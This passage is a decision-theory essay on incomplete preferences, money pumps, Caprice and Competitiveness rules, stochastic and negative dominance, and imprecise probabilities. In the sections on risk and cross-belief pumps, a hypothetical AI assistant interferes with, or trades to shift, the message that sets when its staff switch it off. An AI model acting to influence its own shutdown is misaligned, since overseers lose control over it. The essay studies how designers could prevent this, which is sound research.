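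Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with foresight doesn't need a contract. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent with several utility functions rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of them and better according to at least one, and picks freely among the rest. If the agent knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom pizza, because pepperoni is better by both David's and John's standards. If it doesn't know about the pepperoni, it won't notice it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. On this view, the contract is useful only when someone with foresight, such as a designer, sets the preferences of an agent without foresight.

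Thornley also doubted that filling the gaps would always help in that case. Suppose a shortsighted agent chooses between A and B, picking A with probability p. There is a 0.5 chance that it could later swap B for A⁺, and a 0.5 chance that it could later swap A for B⁺. Its chance of missing a sure improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so the designer can't reduce this chance by making the agent always pick A or always pick B.

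The example is less damaging than it looks, because the designer can still improve the outcomes. Suppose the agent picks A half the time and always refuses the later swap, so that it ends up with A or B equally often. If the designer makes it choose B and then swap for A⁺ whenever it would have picked A, it ends up with A⁺ or B equally often.

Wentworth answered that the problem is ignorance rather than shortsightedness. John and David may plan ahead and still not know, when offered anchovy for their mushroom pizza, whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley replied that the agent can treat such a trade as a lottery.

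Let q be the chance that the offer of pepperoni follows, and suppose the agent would accept it. Trading mushroom for anchovy is then worth 3 − q to David and 1 + 2q to John, compared with 1 and 2 for keeping the mushroom pizza. If q is 0.5 or more, the trade is better for David and at least as good for John, so the Caprice Rule requires it. If q is less than 0.5, the agent has a preference gap between trading and keeping the mushroom pizza, and it can keep the pizza without accepting a sure loss.

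This answers the charge that the agent suffers sure losses, but Wentworth and Lorell are concerned with average results over many possible offers. The Caprice Rule can also produce good average results if the agent applies it to whole plans before it knows which offers will come. The agent then rejects the plan of keeping both vetoes because that plan gives David and John less than the contract does.

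The rule still leaves several plans to choose from. In the unbalanced case, the agent could waive David's veto every time, which gives David 2.2 and John 2.6, or a quarter of the time, which gives David 2.8 and John 1.4. Neither plan is better for both, so the agent's preferences still don't rank them. But whichever plan it adopts, its behavior will fit some weighting of the two utility functions. Thornley and Petersen can therefore say that the agent never had to complete its preferences, and Wentworth can say that it behaves as if it had.

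### Can a pump rely on cross-belief comparisons alone?

In all these pumps, the agent can exchange one option for the other. The assistant can't exchange its last-evening write-up (a) for its week-long experiment (c), because only one of the two jobs is available once the message has arrived. Suppose a⁻ is a slightly worse write-up, and the assistant has a gap between c and both a and a⁻. Its preferences then have the same structure as in Chang's pump, but the pump is impossible because the trader would have to offer c in exchange for a, and then a⁻ in exchange for c.

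Gustafsson accepts that the argument works only if a money pump is possible. He considers the economist Peter Wakker's objection that completeness requires preferences between options that nobody could choose between. He responds as he does to the case of Maurice, by describing options only in terms of what the agent may reasonably care about. Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about which alternative was on offer, so "home when the alternative is Rome" becomes "home without being a coward". Someone could choose between that and mountaineering.

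Whether this works for the assistant depends on what it cares about. If all that matters about a is that no time is left for corrections, the staff could do the same in a long week by locking the file as soon as the assistant finishes. The assistant could then choose between that write-up and c, and the pump would be possible. But if the assistant also cares that it will be off by tomorrow, a cannot happen in a long week. Gustafsson would have to show that the assistant has no good reason to care about this, but being switched off seems at least as good a reason as being a coward.

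Before the message arrives, a trade can offer both a and c if it affects which message is sent. Suppose the staff intend to send E, but a trader can change their minds. The assistant swaps its last evening and a for a long week and c, then swaps back on terms that leave it with a⁻. It would have done better not to change the message. An assistant that remembered turning down a would refuse to swap back, so Thornley's rule protects it here as well. The pump also fails if the assistant cares who decides when it is switched off, since the trade then changes the options, as the engineer's offer did.

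Another pump requires no influence over the message. If nothing settles k, the exchange rate between gains, the assistant has a gap between the plans "a, d" and "b, c", and it chooses between them when it loads a program. Because both programs are available on the same morning, a trader could persuade it to replace the writing program with the experiment's program, and then to replace that with a flawed writing program that produces a⁻. But these trades exploit the lack of a value for k, not the gap between a and c. The designers could stop the pump by giving the assistant a value for k, and it would still have no preference between a and c.

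## How can an agent choose under risk when some outcomes are incomparable?

The traders in the money pumps offered definite items, such as an album for an egg, but most choices have uncertain outcomes. On the morning before its message arrives, anything the laboratory assistant does is a gamble that may end in a last-evening write-up (a) or a week-long experiment (c). If it has a preference gap between those outcomes, it still needs a way to compare the gambles. Suppose its probabilities are precise, so that every preference gap comes from its values.

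### Several utility functions at once

No single utility function can represent an agent with gaps, but a set of functions can. If U is the set, then for any two lotteries f and g,

f ≽ g if and only if EUᵤ(f) ≥ EUᵤ(g) for every u in U.

When the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the agent has a gap.

Suppose Thornley's agent, which can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album, has two utility functions. The egg is worth 10 on u₁ and 4 on u₂, and the album is worth 4 on u₁ and 10 on u₂. Getting nothing is worth 0 on both. The agent can choose one of three raffle tickets.

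| Ticket | Prizes | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | egg 50%, album 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Blue | egg 50%, nothing 50% | 5 | 2 |
| Green | album 80%, nothing 20% | 3.2 | 8 |

Both functions rank red above blue, so the agent prefers red to blue. It has a gap between red and green, because u₁ ranks red higher and u₂ ranks green higher.

Aumann took an early step towards this representation in 1962, but one of the theorems was false as stated. Aumann repaired it in 1964 by assuming either that finitely many linear functions define the preferences or a stronger continuity axiom. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved that preferences satisfying the other standard axioms always have such a representation if the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does.

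### A dollar in one of two boxes

Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes a case in which this method gives a surprising answer. An agent has a gap between two items, here the egg and the album. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in which of two opaque boxes, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The agent sees where the dollar goes but not where the items go, and may take one box.

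| | Egg in left box | Egg in right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take left | egg | album |
| Take right | album and $1 | egg and $1 |

Suppose the dollar adds 0.1 to either item on both functions. On u₁, the left box is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the right box is worth 0.5 × 4.1 + 0.5 × 10.1 = 7.1. The figures for u₂ are the same. The particular numbers don't matter, because for any u,

EUᵤ(right) − EUᵤ(left) = ½[u(egg + $1) − u(egg)] + ½[u(album + $1) − u(album)],

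and both brackets are positive. So the agent prefers the right box.

Reasoning state by state gives no such preference. If the egg is on the left, the agent is choosing between the egg alone and the album plus a dollar. If the egg is on the right, the choice is between the album alone and the egg plus a dollar. The agent has a preferential gap in both cases, so it knows that it would not prefer the right box if it could look inside.

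Hare thought both lines of reasoning had force, but leaned towards prospectism, the theory that an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. The left box never has the highest expected utility, so under prospectism the agent must take the right one.

### The case for taking either box

Bales and colleagues think the agent may take either box. They call an option competitive if its result is no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out. Under their rule, Competitiveness, any competitive option is permissible. A stronger version also requires the agent to choose a competitive option whenever one exists.

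Hare argued that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and that the agent knows of no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues answer with a person who has lost everything in a fire. A charity flips a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes on the left and the charity also adds a suit to each box. The person wants the casual voucher with a suit far more than any other combination, and only the left box can contain it. Yet both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of the suit, and the right box also has the dollar, so counting the items separately wrongly favors the right box. This defeats Hare's argument as stated, but not the calculation with utility functions, which assigns values to whole combinations.

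Hare also compared the two boxes with a single box that holds the egg or the album, which the agent can take with or without a dollar. The agent should obviously take the dollar, and the prizes and probabilities are the same as before. Bales and colleagues reply that taking the dollar gives a better result in every state when there is one box, but in no state when there are two. They add that the dollar is worth taking with the single box whatever the odds, whereas prospectism requires the agent to choose the box with the dollar over the other box only when the odds are nearly even. If the egg is on the left with probability 5/6, the left box is worth 9 on u₁ and the right box 5.1, while on u₂ they are worth 5 and 9.1, so the agent may take either. With these two functions, it must take the right box only if the chance that the egg is on the left is between about 0.492 and 0.508.

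That sensitivity is less strange than it looks, because at uneven odds the boxes differ in which item they probably contain, and the agent can't compare the items.

The philosopher Ryan Doody raises a more troubling objection in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (2019). He argues that prospectism can require an agent to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and is probably worse. For example, the agent might choose between two wheels, each with five equally likely results.

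| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wheel | egg + $1 | egg + $2 | egg + $3 | egg + $4 | album |
| Blue wheel | album + $1 | egg + $1 | egg + $2 | egg + $3 | egg + $4 |

The blue wheel's prize is a dollar worse than the red wheel's in three results out of five, and the agent has a preferential gap between the two wheels' prizes in the other two. But the blue wheel offers the same prizes overall as the red wheel, except that its album comes with an extra dollar. The blue wheel therefore ranks higher under every utility function.

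### The case for taking the dollar

Anyone who rejects this verdict has to give up Stochastic Dominance, a principle that is hard to do without. Roughly, it requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. The blue wheel and the right box both meet this condition.

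Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the principle against Competitiveness by denying that an agent should generally defer to what it would think if it knew everything. Suppose one bet gives an egg, plus a dollar if a coin lands heads, and another gives an egg, plus a dollar if the same coin lands tails. Once the coin has landed, a fully informed agent prefers the bet that pays the dollar, but beforehand the agent should be indifferent. Anyone who wants the agent to copy its informed self's lack of preference over the boxes needs to explain why it shouldn't also copy that self's preference over the bets.

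They also show that a close variant of the stronger rule leads to cycles. Their example uses three gambles over three equally likely states. Each gamble gives the egg with a dollar in one state, the plain egg in another and the album in the third, in an order that differs between gambles.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | egg + $1 | album | egg |
| Blue | egg | egg + $1 | album |
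| Green | album | egg | egg + $1 |

Red is better than blue in state 1, and the agent has gaps between them in the other two states, so the strong version of Competitiveness requires choosing red over blue. For the same reason, it requires blue over green and green over red, which completes a cycle. The weaker version avoids the cycle because it never requires anything.

Francis and Gustafsson's argument against the weaker version begins with swaps. An agent facing a coin toss between the egg and nothing shouldn't care which of them goes with heads, since the egg is clearly better than nothing. The same is true of the album and nothing. Now list the prizes of four gambles over three equally likely states:

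- egg, album, nothing
- nothing, album, egg
- album, nothing, egg
- album, egg, nothing

Each gamble swaps "nothing" with either the egg or the album in the gamble before it and leaves the remaining state unchanged. By the sure-thing principle and transitivity, the agent is indifferent between the top gamble and the bottom one. Those two gambles have the same outcome in the last state, so by the sure-thing principle the agent is also indifferent between "egg on heads, album on tails" and "album on heads, egg on tails". The left box is therefore exactly as good as a box with its contents reversed. The right box is better than that reversed box by a dollar in both states, so the agent must prefer the right box to the left one.

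A defender of Competitiveness has to reject at least one of transitivity, the sure-thing principle and indifference to the swaps. All three seem more plausible than the claim that the agent may leave the dollar.

### Marbles and matchsticks

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman accepts that the agent should take the dollar, but shows that the method behind that verdict has a stranger consequence. He imagines Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks. She would happily give one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she has a gap between keeping what she has and giving two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and giving two matchsticks for four marbles. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, up to quite large numbers, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk as such.

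In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of those two trades she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, which she would like. But she will never receive that average, because she will make only one of the trades, and she doesn't prefer either to what she has.

The conflict is between two principles, which Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, states for lotteries f, g and h:

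- **Negative Dominance.** If f ≻ g, then o ≻ o′ for some o in the support of f and some o′ in the support of g. (The support of a lottery is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability.)
- **Independence.** For any h and any α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h.

Lederman also assumes that if only one of Mira's goods varies in a game, she is indifferent between the game and its average result. This is close to a definition of valuing each good linearly and being risk-neutral. The table shows changes in Mira's holdings as (matchsticks, marbles), with every result in a row equally likely.

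| Game | Results | Compared with keeping what she has |
|---|---|---|
| Only Matchsticks | (4, 0), (−4, 0) | indifferent |
| Only Marbles | (0, 4), (0, −4) | indifferent |
| Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | indifferent |
| Improved Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | preferred |
| Hard Game | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | preferred |

The Die Roll is an even mixture of the two games above it, so Independence implies that Mira is indifferent between it and what she has. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to one bad result and four matchsticks to the other, so she prefers it to the Die Roll.

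In the Improved Die Roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is as good as their average, (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2). Independence lets us replace each pair with its average, which turns the Improved Die Roll into the Hard Game. Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has. Negative Dominance forbids this, because she prefers neither of the game's results to what she has.

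Suppose one utility function values a matchstick at 3 and a marble at 1, and another reverses these values. The trade (4, −2) is worth 10 on the first function and −2 on the second, while (−2, 4) is worth −2 and 10. Each trade alone leaves a gap because it is better than no trade on one function and worse on the other, but the coin toss has an expected value of 4 on both.

Negative Dominance doesn't rule out preferring the right box in Hare's case, because the right box might contain the egg with a dollar and the left box might contain the plain egg. The principle requires only that some possible prize from the preferred option be better than some possible prize from the other, even if they occur in different states. This makes it weaker than Competitiveness, which has problems even in games where only one good varies. Suppose Mira chooses between Only Matchsticks, with the loss on heads,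 and a game that loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The marble game has the better average, (0, 1) against (0, 0), so she should prefer it. But she plausibly has a preference gap between the two games' outcomes on heads and another on tails. If so, Competitiveness lets her choose Only Matchsticks.

### What each way out costs

Mira could keep Independence and give up Negative Dominance. Then, when she chooses for herself, she may keep what she has or make either trade. But if a coin will pick the trade for her, she must accept the coin flip. Lederman calls this a "fetish" for global features of games, since her preference for the flip can't come from a preference for any of the prizes.

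One explanation is that betterness is complete but vague. The Hard Game might be definitely better for Mira even though neither trade is definitely better. Broome could accept this, since he treats apparent incomparability as vagueness, but it won't work for those who think some outcomes are incomparable even when everything is precise. Another explanation comes from Levi's theory, which permits Mira to choose an option only if it is best on at least one of her value functions. She then may not keep what she has when both trades are available, so it isn't strange that she must accept the coin toss. Lederman finds this implausible, because Mira may keep what she has when only one of the trades is available.

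Francis and Gustafsson deny that there is anything to explain. Suppose someone must choose between a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so a person who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the certain job, even if they find it incomparable to each of the other two packages. On this view, preferences between gambles come from the things people care about, such as pay and time off, and Negative Dominance gives too much weight to overall rankings of outcomes. This seems the best reply to the charge of fetishism. It assumes, however, that a pay advantage in one state can offset a pay disadvantage in another independently of vacation, which a defender of Negative Dominance would dispute.

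In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) describe a case where separate treatment is more compelling, because the considerations belong to different people. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. Under the alternative, both become slightly better-off artists if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. Every possible result of one policy is incomparable with every possible result of the other, so Negative Dominance implies that neither policy is better. Yet the alternative gives each person a better prospect, because each still has an even chance of either life and the artist's life is now better.

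Tarsney and colleagues argue from this that betterness is complete, but they think someone who believes in incomparability should probably give up Negative Dominance. Lederman is more cautious about extending the lesson to Mira, because fairness to two people matters in a way that fairness to marbles and matchsticks doesn't.

Mira could instead keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong theory that includes Stochastic Dominance and values a lottery at its average result whenever the agent can rank all the lottery's prizes against each other. Mira would accept an even chance of gaining four of each item or losing two of each, but would have a gap between the Hard Game and what she has. The drawback is that mixing lotteries can change their value in unfamiliar ways. Mira must deny either that the Die Roll is as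 good as what she has or that the Improved Die Roll is as good as the Hard Game, although in each comparison, each half of one option is exactly as good as the corresponding half of the other. Mira isn't averse to risk, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this.

Changing her attitude to risk wouldn't help her much either, because Lederman derives a similar conflict for agents who are risk-averse or for whom each extra marble adds less value than the last.

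Completing Mira's preferences would remove the conflict. Lederman counts this as only weak evidence for completeness, because comparisons between gambles may be less well behaved than comparisons between outcomes. That is reasonable if the question is what rationality requires, but a designer still needs the agent to choose between gambles.

### Before the message arrives

The assistant's local rankings already correspond to a set of utility functions, one for each admissible pair of k and m. If k is 1 and m can be anything from −2 to 2, the write-up is worth 1 and the experiment is worth anything from −1 to 3. The assistant therefore has a gap between a and c that remains after any sweetening below 2.

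Suppose the staff will toss a coin to choose the message, and the assistant can connect through either of two terminals. On the left terminal, heads brings E and the write-up, and tails brings the long week and the experiment. The right terminal reverses the messages and adds 0.1 to the value of either job. This is Hare's case with messages in place of boxes. The right terminal has higher expected utility on every utility function, so the assistant takes it, which changes the message that arrives however the coin lands. A gap between a and c therefore doesn't prevent the assistant from interfering with the message when the overall chance of E stays the same.

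Despite the gap, a small bonus can also be enough to make the assistant change the probability of E slightly. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 is worth between −0.02 and 0.02 to the assistant, since this multiplies the difference between a and c by 0.01. The assistant would therefore make this change for a bonus of 0.03, although a bonus of 1 wouldn't make it prefer a to c.

Lederman's puzzle arises if the staff can also offer a definite midweek switch-off. Suppose one utility function values the write-up at 10, the midweek job at 3 and the experiment at 0, and the other values them at 0, 3 and 10. The assistant then has a gap between the midweek job and each of the others. But an even chance of the write-up or the experiment is worth 5 on both functions, so the assistant would rather leave its switch-off time to the coin than have the staff fix it at midweek. If it followed Negative Dominance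 instead, it would have no preference between the two.

Its designers could remove both the midweek preference and the effect of the bonus by leaving the zero point of each schedule open, so that m can be any number. The assistant would then have a gap between any two gambles that give E different probabilities. It would still prefer the right terminal, because both terminals give E the same probability. No bonus would lead it to change the chance of E, but it would also not prefer a gamble that made both jobs far better if that gamble made E even slightly more likely. Thornley's Neutrality+, which has the agent ignore how likely each length of operation is, would settle such choices.

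## What changes when the agent's probabilities are imprecise?

An agent can value every outcome exactly and still be unable to rank its options, because it doesn't know how likely the outcomes are. After message E, for example, the laboratory assistant couldn't rank the write-up (a) against tidying the data (b), because its credal set made (a) worth anything from 2 to 7 and (b) worth exactly 4. This problem arises within a single belief state, but imprecise agents also have trouble when they move from one belief state to another.

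### Why an agent might have no exact probability

Elga (2010) argues against credal sets in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The next object might also be toothpaste, but the evidence doesn't favour a probability of 54% over 18% or 91%. More computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is unspecific. It seems natural to answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%.

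The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes another motive for imprecise probabilities, from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set can give red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, which allows for a dislike of unknown odds.

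We can picture a credal set as a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. A credal set includes information about how probabilities are related that a list of ranges would lose. For example, if a coin has an unknown bias, heads and tails may each have any probability from 0 to 1, but each member's two probabilities add up to 1.

### Bewley's unanimity rule

The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with a credal set should prefer one act to another only when the whole set agrees. If P is the set and u is the agent's utility function, then

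f ≽ g if and only if Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p in P.

The rule resembles the one for several utility functions, except that the probabilities vary and the utilities stay fixed. It compares acts under one probability function at a time, so two acts can have overlapping ranges of expected utility without a preference gap between them. For example, let a⁺ be the write-up with a bonus of 1 whether or not anyone reads it. Its expected utility ranges from 3 to 8, which overlaps with the range for a, but it is higher than a's under every probability function.

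Liu (2020), in *Incomplete Preference and Indeterminate Comparative Probabilities*, instead derives imprecise beliefs from preferences. Savage's agent must think one of two events more probable or both equally probable, but Liu's agent may neither prefer betting on one of them nor be indifferent between the bets, in which case it has no view about how their probabilities compare. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, prove that a theory of such preferences is mathematically equivalent to one that starts from the bets an agent would accept, if there is a worst act.

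One could also reverse Bewley's rule and let the agent weakly prefer f to g whenever f is worth at least as much as g on *at least one* function. This makes its preferences complete but not transitive. The assistant would weakly prefer a to b because a is worth 7 on one function, and it would weakly prefer b to a⁺ because a⁺ is worth only 3 on another. But it would not weakly prefer a to a⁺, since a is worth less than a⁺ on every function.

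Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study what lies between these extremes. They imagine an agent with several selves, each with its own credal set, and consider two tests for comparing f with g. The first requires some self for which f is at least as good on every function in its credal set. The second requires every self to have at least one function on which f is at least as good. Completeness corresponds to weakly preferring f when it passes either test, which makes the agent readier to rank acts. A weakened form of transitivity, which protects only the ranking of sure outcomes, corresponds to requiring both tests, which makes the agent more cautious. An agent that satisfies both conditions averages the margins by which f passes or fails the two tests.

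### Three rules for choosing

Bewley's rule ranks pairs of acts, but an agent also has to choose from a menu. Maximality permits an act unless another has higher expected utility on every probability function in the credal set. E-admissibility, which Levi defends, permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set. Maximin expected utility selects the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

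*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which all three rules disagree. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and the agent chooses one of six acts.

| Act | Heads | Tails | Range of expected utility | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.8 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 to 2.88 | maximality, E-admissibility |
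| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.7 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.3 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | none |

The three rules differ over act 5. Act 2 is best if the probability of heads is below 0.4, act 3 is best between 0.4 and 2/3, and act 1 is best above 2/3. Act 5 is never best, so it isn't E-admissible. Maximality permits it because no single act beats it throughout the range, and maximin selects it because its minimum expected value, 2.35, is the highest. All three rules reject acts 4 and 6, since act 5 beats act 4 and act 1 beats act 6 on every probability function.

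The case for act 5 weakens if the agent can randomise. Suppose it takes act 2 with probability 0.2 and act 3 with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if it lands tails. This mixture has higher expected utility than act 5 under every probability function, so maximality and maximin both rule out act 5 when the mixture is available.

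Whether imprecise beliefs leave gaps in an agent's preferences depends on which rule it follows. Maximality and E-admissibility let the assistant either write up or tidy its data. Maximin requires it to tidy, because the worst case is 4 for tidying and 2 for writing up. Maximin also accounts for Ellsberg's choices of red over blue and "not red" over "not blue", since the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". It ranks every pair of acts, but only by their worst cases.

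### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with a credal set is acceptable. In his example, someone offers an agent Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. Both bets are on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". The agent cares only about money, knows about both offers from the start, and learns nothing about H between them. Its credal set assigns H probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8.

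| Course of action | If H | If not H | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | $5 | $5 | 5 |
| Take only Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| Take only Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Refuse both bets | $0 | $0 | 0 |

An agent with a precise probability accepts Bet A if that probability is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. The imprecise agent's probabilities do not determine whether it should accept or refuse either bet, so it may refuse both, although taking both would have given it $5 for certain.

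The agent could act as if its probability were the midpoint of its range, 0.45. It would then accept both bets, but Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is odd for the evidence to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true.

Another proposal is that the agent's beliefs narrow when it acts. When it refuses Bet A, it would drop every probability below 0.6 and then accept Bet B. Elga answers that putting on a poncho shouldn't make anyone confident that it will rain.

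The best replies leave the agent's beliefs unchanged and appeal to planning or memory. Before the first offer, the agent can compare the four courses of action in the table. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every probability function, so maximality rules out refusing both. The agent can adopt any of the other three plans and stick to it. Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down has the same effect. An agent that refuses Bet A has turned down a sure $5, so it won't refuse the second bet too and end up with nothing.

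Elga objects using the example of Sally, who also cares only about money. A plan might require her to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A, but she may refuse Bet B if it is the only bet she is ever offered. Her beliefs and the payoffs of Bet B are the same in both situations, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept the bet in one and allow her to refuse it in the other. He also finds it implausible that rationality forbids breaking plans for no further reason.

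This is the separability principle from the money pump arguments in another setting, and the same answer is available. Sally gives up nothing she prefers by letting her plan decide. Keeping the plan also gets her a result she prefers to refusing both bets, whereas sparing mirrors has no such benefit. Elga may still be right that Sally isn't irrational if she ignores her plan, but a designer who wants an agent to collect the $5 only needs the agent to follow its plan.

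An agent who follows maximin avoids the problem without a plan. If the agent has accepted Bet A, stopping there could be worth as little as −5, so it also accepts Bet B and gets 5. If it has refused Bet A, Bet B alone could be worth as little as −7.5, so it refuses that too. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so an agent who looks ahead accepts Bet A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his argument, but adds that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that some imprecise models, though not all, satisfy a slightly weaker principle than Elga's.

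The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, a parallel argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

### When learning makes beliefs less precise

Dilation, in which learning something turns a precise probability into a range, can make maximin agents want to avoid information. The philosopher Roger White illustrates dilation with a fair coin. Let X be a statement the agent knows nothing about. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, then paints over the original markings. Before the toss, the agent's probability for heads is exactly 0.5.

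The coin lands with "X" facing up. It has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so the probability of heads now equals the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" had faced up, the probability of heads would have been one minus the probability of X, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. The agent therefore knew before looking that it would lose its precise probability for heads either way.

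The committee makes this less mysterious. A member who is confident of X treats the result as strong evidence for heads, and a member who is confident that X is false treats it as strong evidence for tails. Each updates correctly. They agreed about the coin at the start only because the toss was fair, and the result makes their disagreement about X relevant to it.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent with precise probabilities, because an agent that learns first can choose the best act for each thing it might learn instead of one act for all of them. Dilation undermines this guarantee when probabilities are imprecise.

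Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) show what goes wrong when probabilities are imprecise with an example in *Can free evidence be bad?*. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent may bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong.

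Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Once the agent learns which urn it is, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet can be worth anything from −1 to 3.

A maximin agent that looks ahead can see that it would refuse the bet after learning about the urn. It therefore values learning at 0 and staying ignorant at 1, so it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning.

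Maximality has less perverse results. After learning, the agent may either bet or refuse, and it can't predict which it will do. A committee member who is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X expects betting to yield 3 if the coin selects urn X and −1 if it selects urn Y, while refusing yields 0 either way. Learning could therefore be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to this member, while paying a small price to remain ignorant is worth slightly less than 1. Neither option is clearly better, so maximality permits the agent to pay to stay ignorant but doesn't require it.

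Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits free learning. Whatever the agent learns, the act with the highest expected utility under any given probability function in its set remains permissible, so learning might turn out at least as well as Good's theorem guarantees for that function. They accept that the agent may sometimes pay to avoid evidence, and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better.

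An agent can do better by choosing a policy before the information arrives. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) calculates the value of information to an agent that judges whole policies in advance. Here, one such policy is to bet on black whichever urn the coin selects. This policy is worth exactly 1 on every probability function, so even a maximin agent would have no reason to pay to avoid the information if it could bind itself to the policy. But once it learned which urn was selected, a maximin agent would want to abandon the policy, because the bet could then be worth −1. An agent that follows maximality would find betting and refusing incomparable, so it could keep to the policy without acting against its preferences.

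Iskandar also notes that the value of information depends on the agent's decision rule. Maximality and E-admissibility don't give information a single value unless the agent has some further way of choosing among the acts they permit.

### Would comparing across belief states help?

When the agent learns which urn the marble came from, it becomes certain either that it was urn X or that it was urn Y, and these two belief states are incompatible. The agent can already compare prizes across them, because 3 is worth the same in both. Its preferences over outcomes are complete, but it still has a gap in its preferences about whether to bet.

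The agent could also compare the bet on black across the two belief states. Suppose it judged the bet at least as good after learning "urn X" as after learning "urn Y". Black would then have a probability of at least 0.5 in urn X and at most 0.5 in urn Y. After "urn X", the bet would be worth between 1 and 3, so the agent would take it. After "urn Y", it would be worth between −1 and 1, so the agent would still have no preference between taking and declining it. If the agent judged the bet equally good in both states, black would have a probability of 0.5 in each urn, and there would be no dilation.

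These comparisons help only because they commit the agent to opinions about the marbles, and it has no evidence for those opinions. Elga's complaint about the poncho also applies to them.

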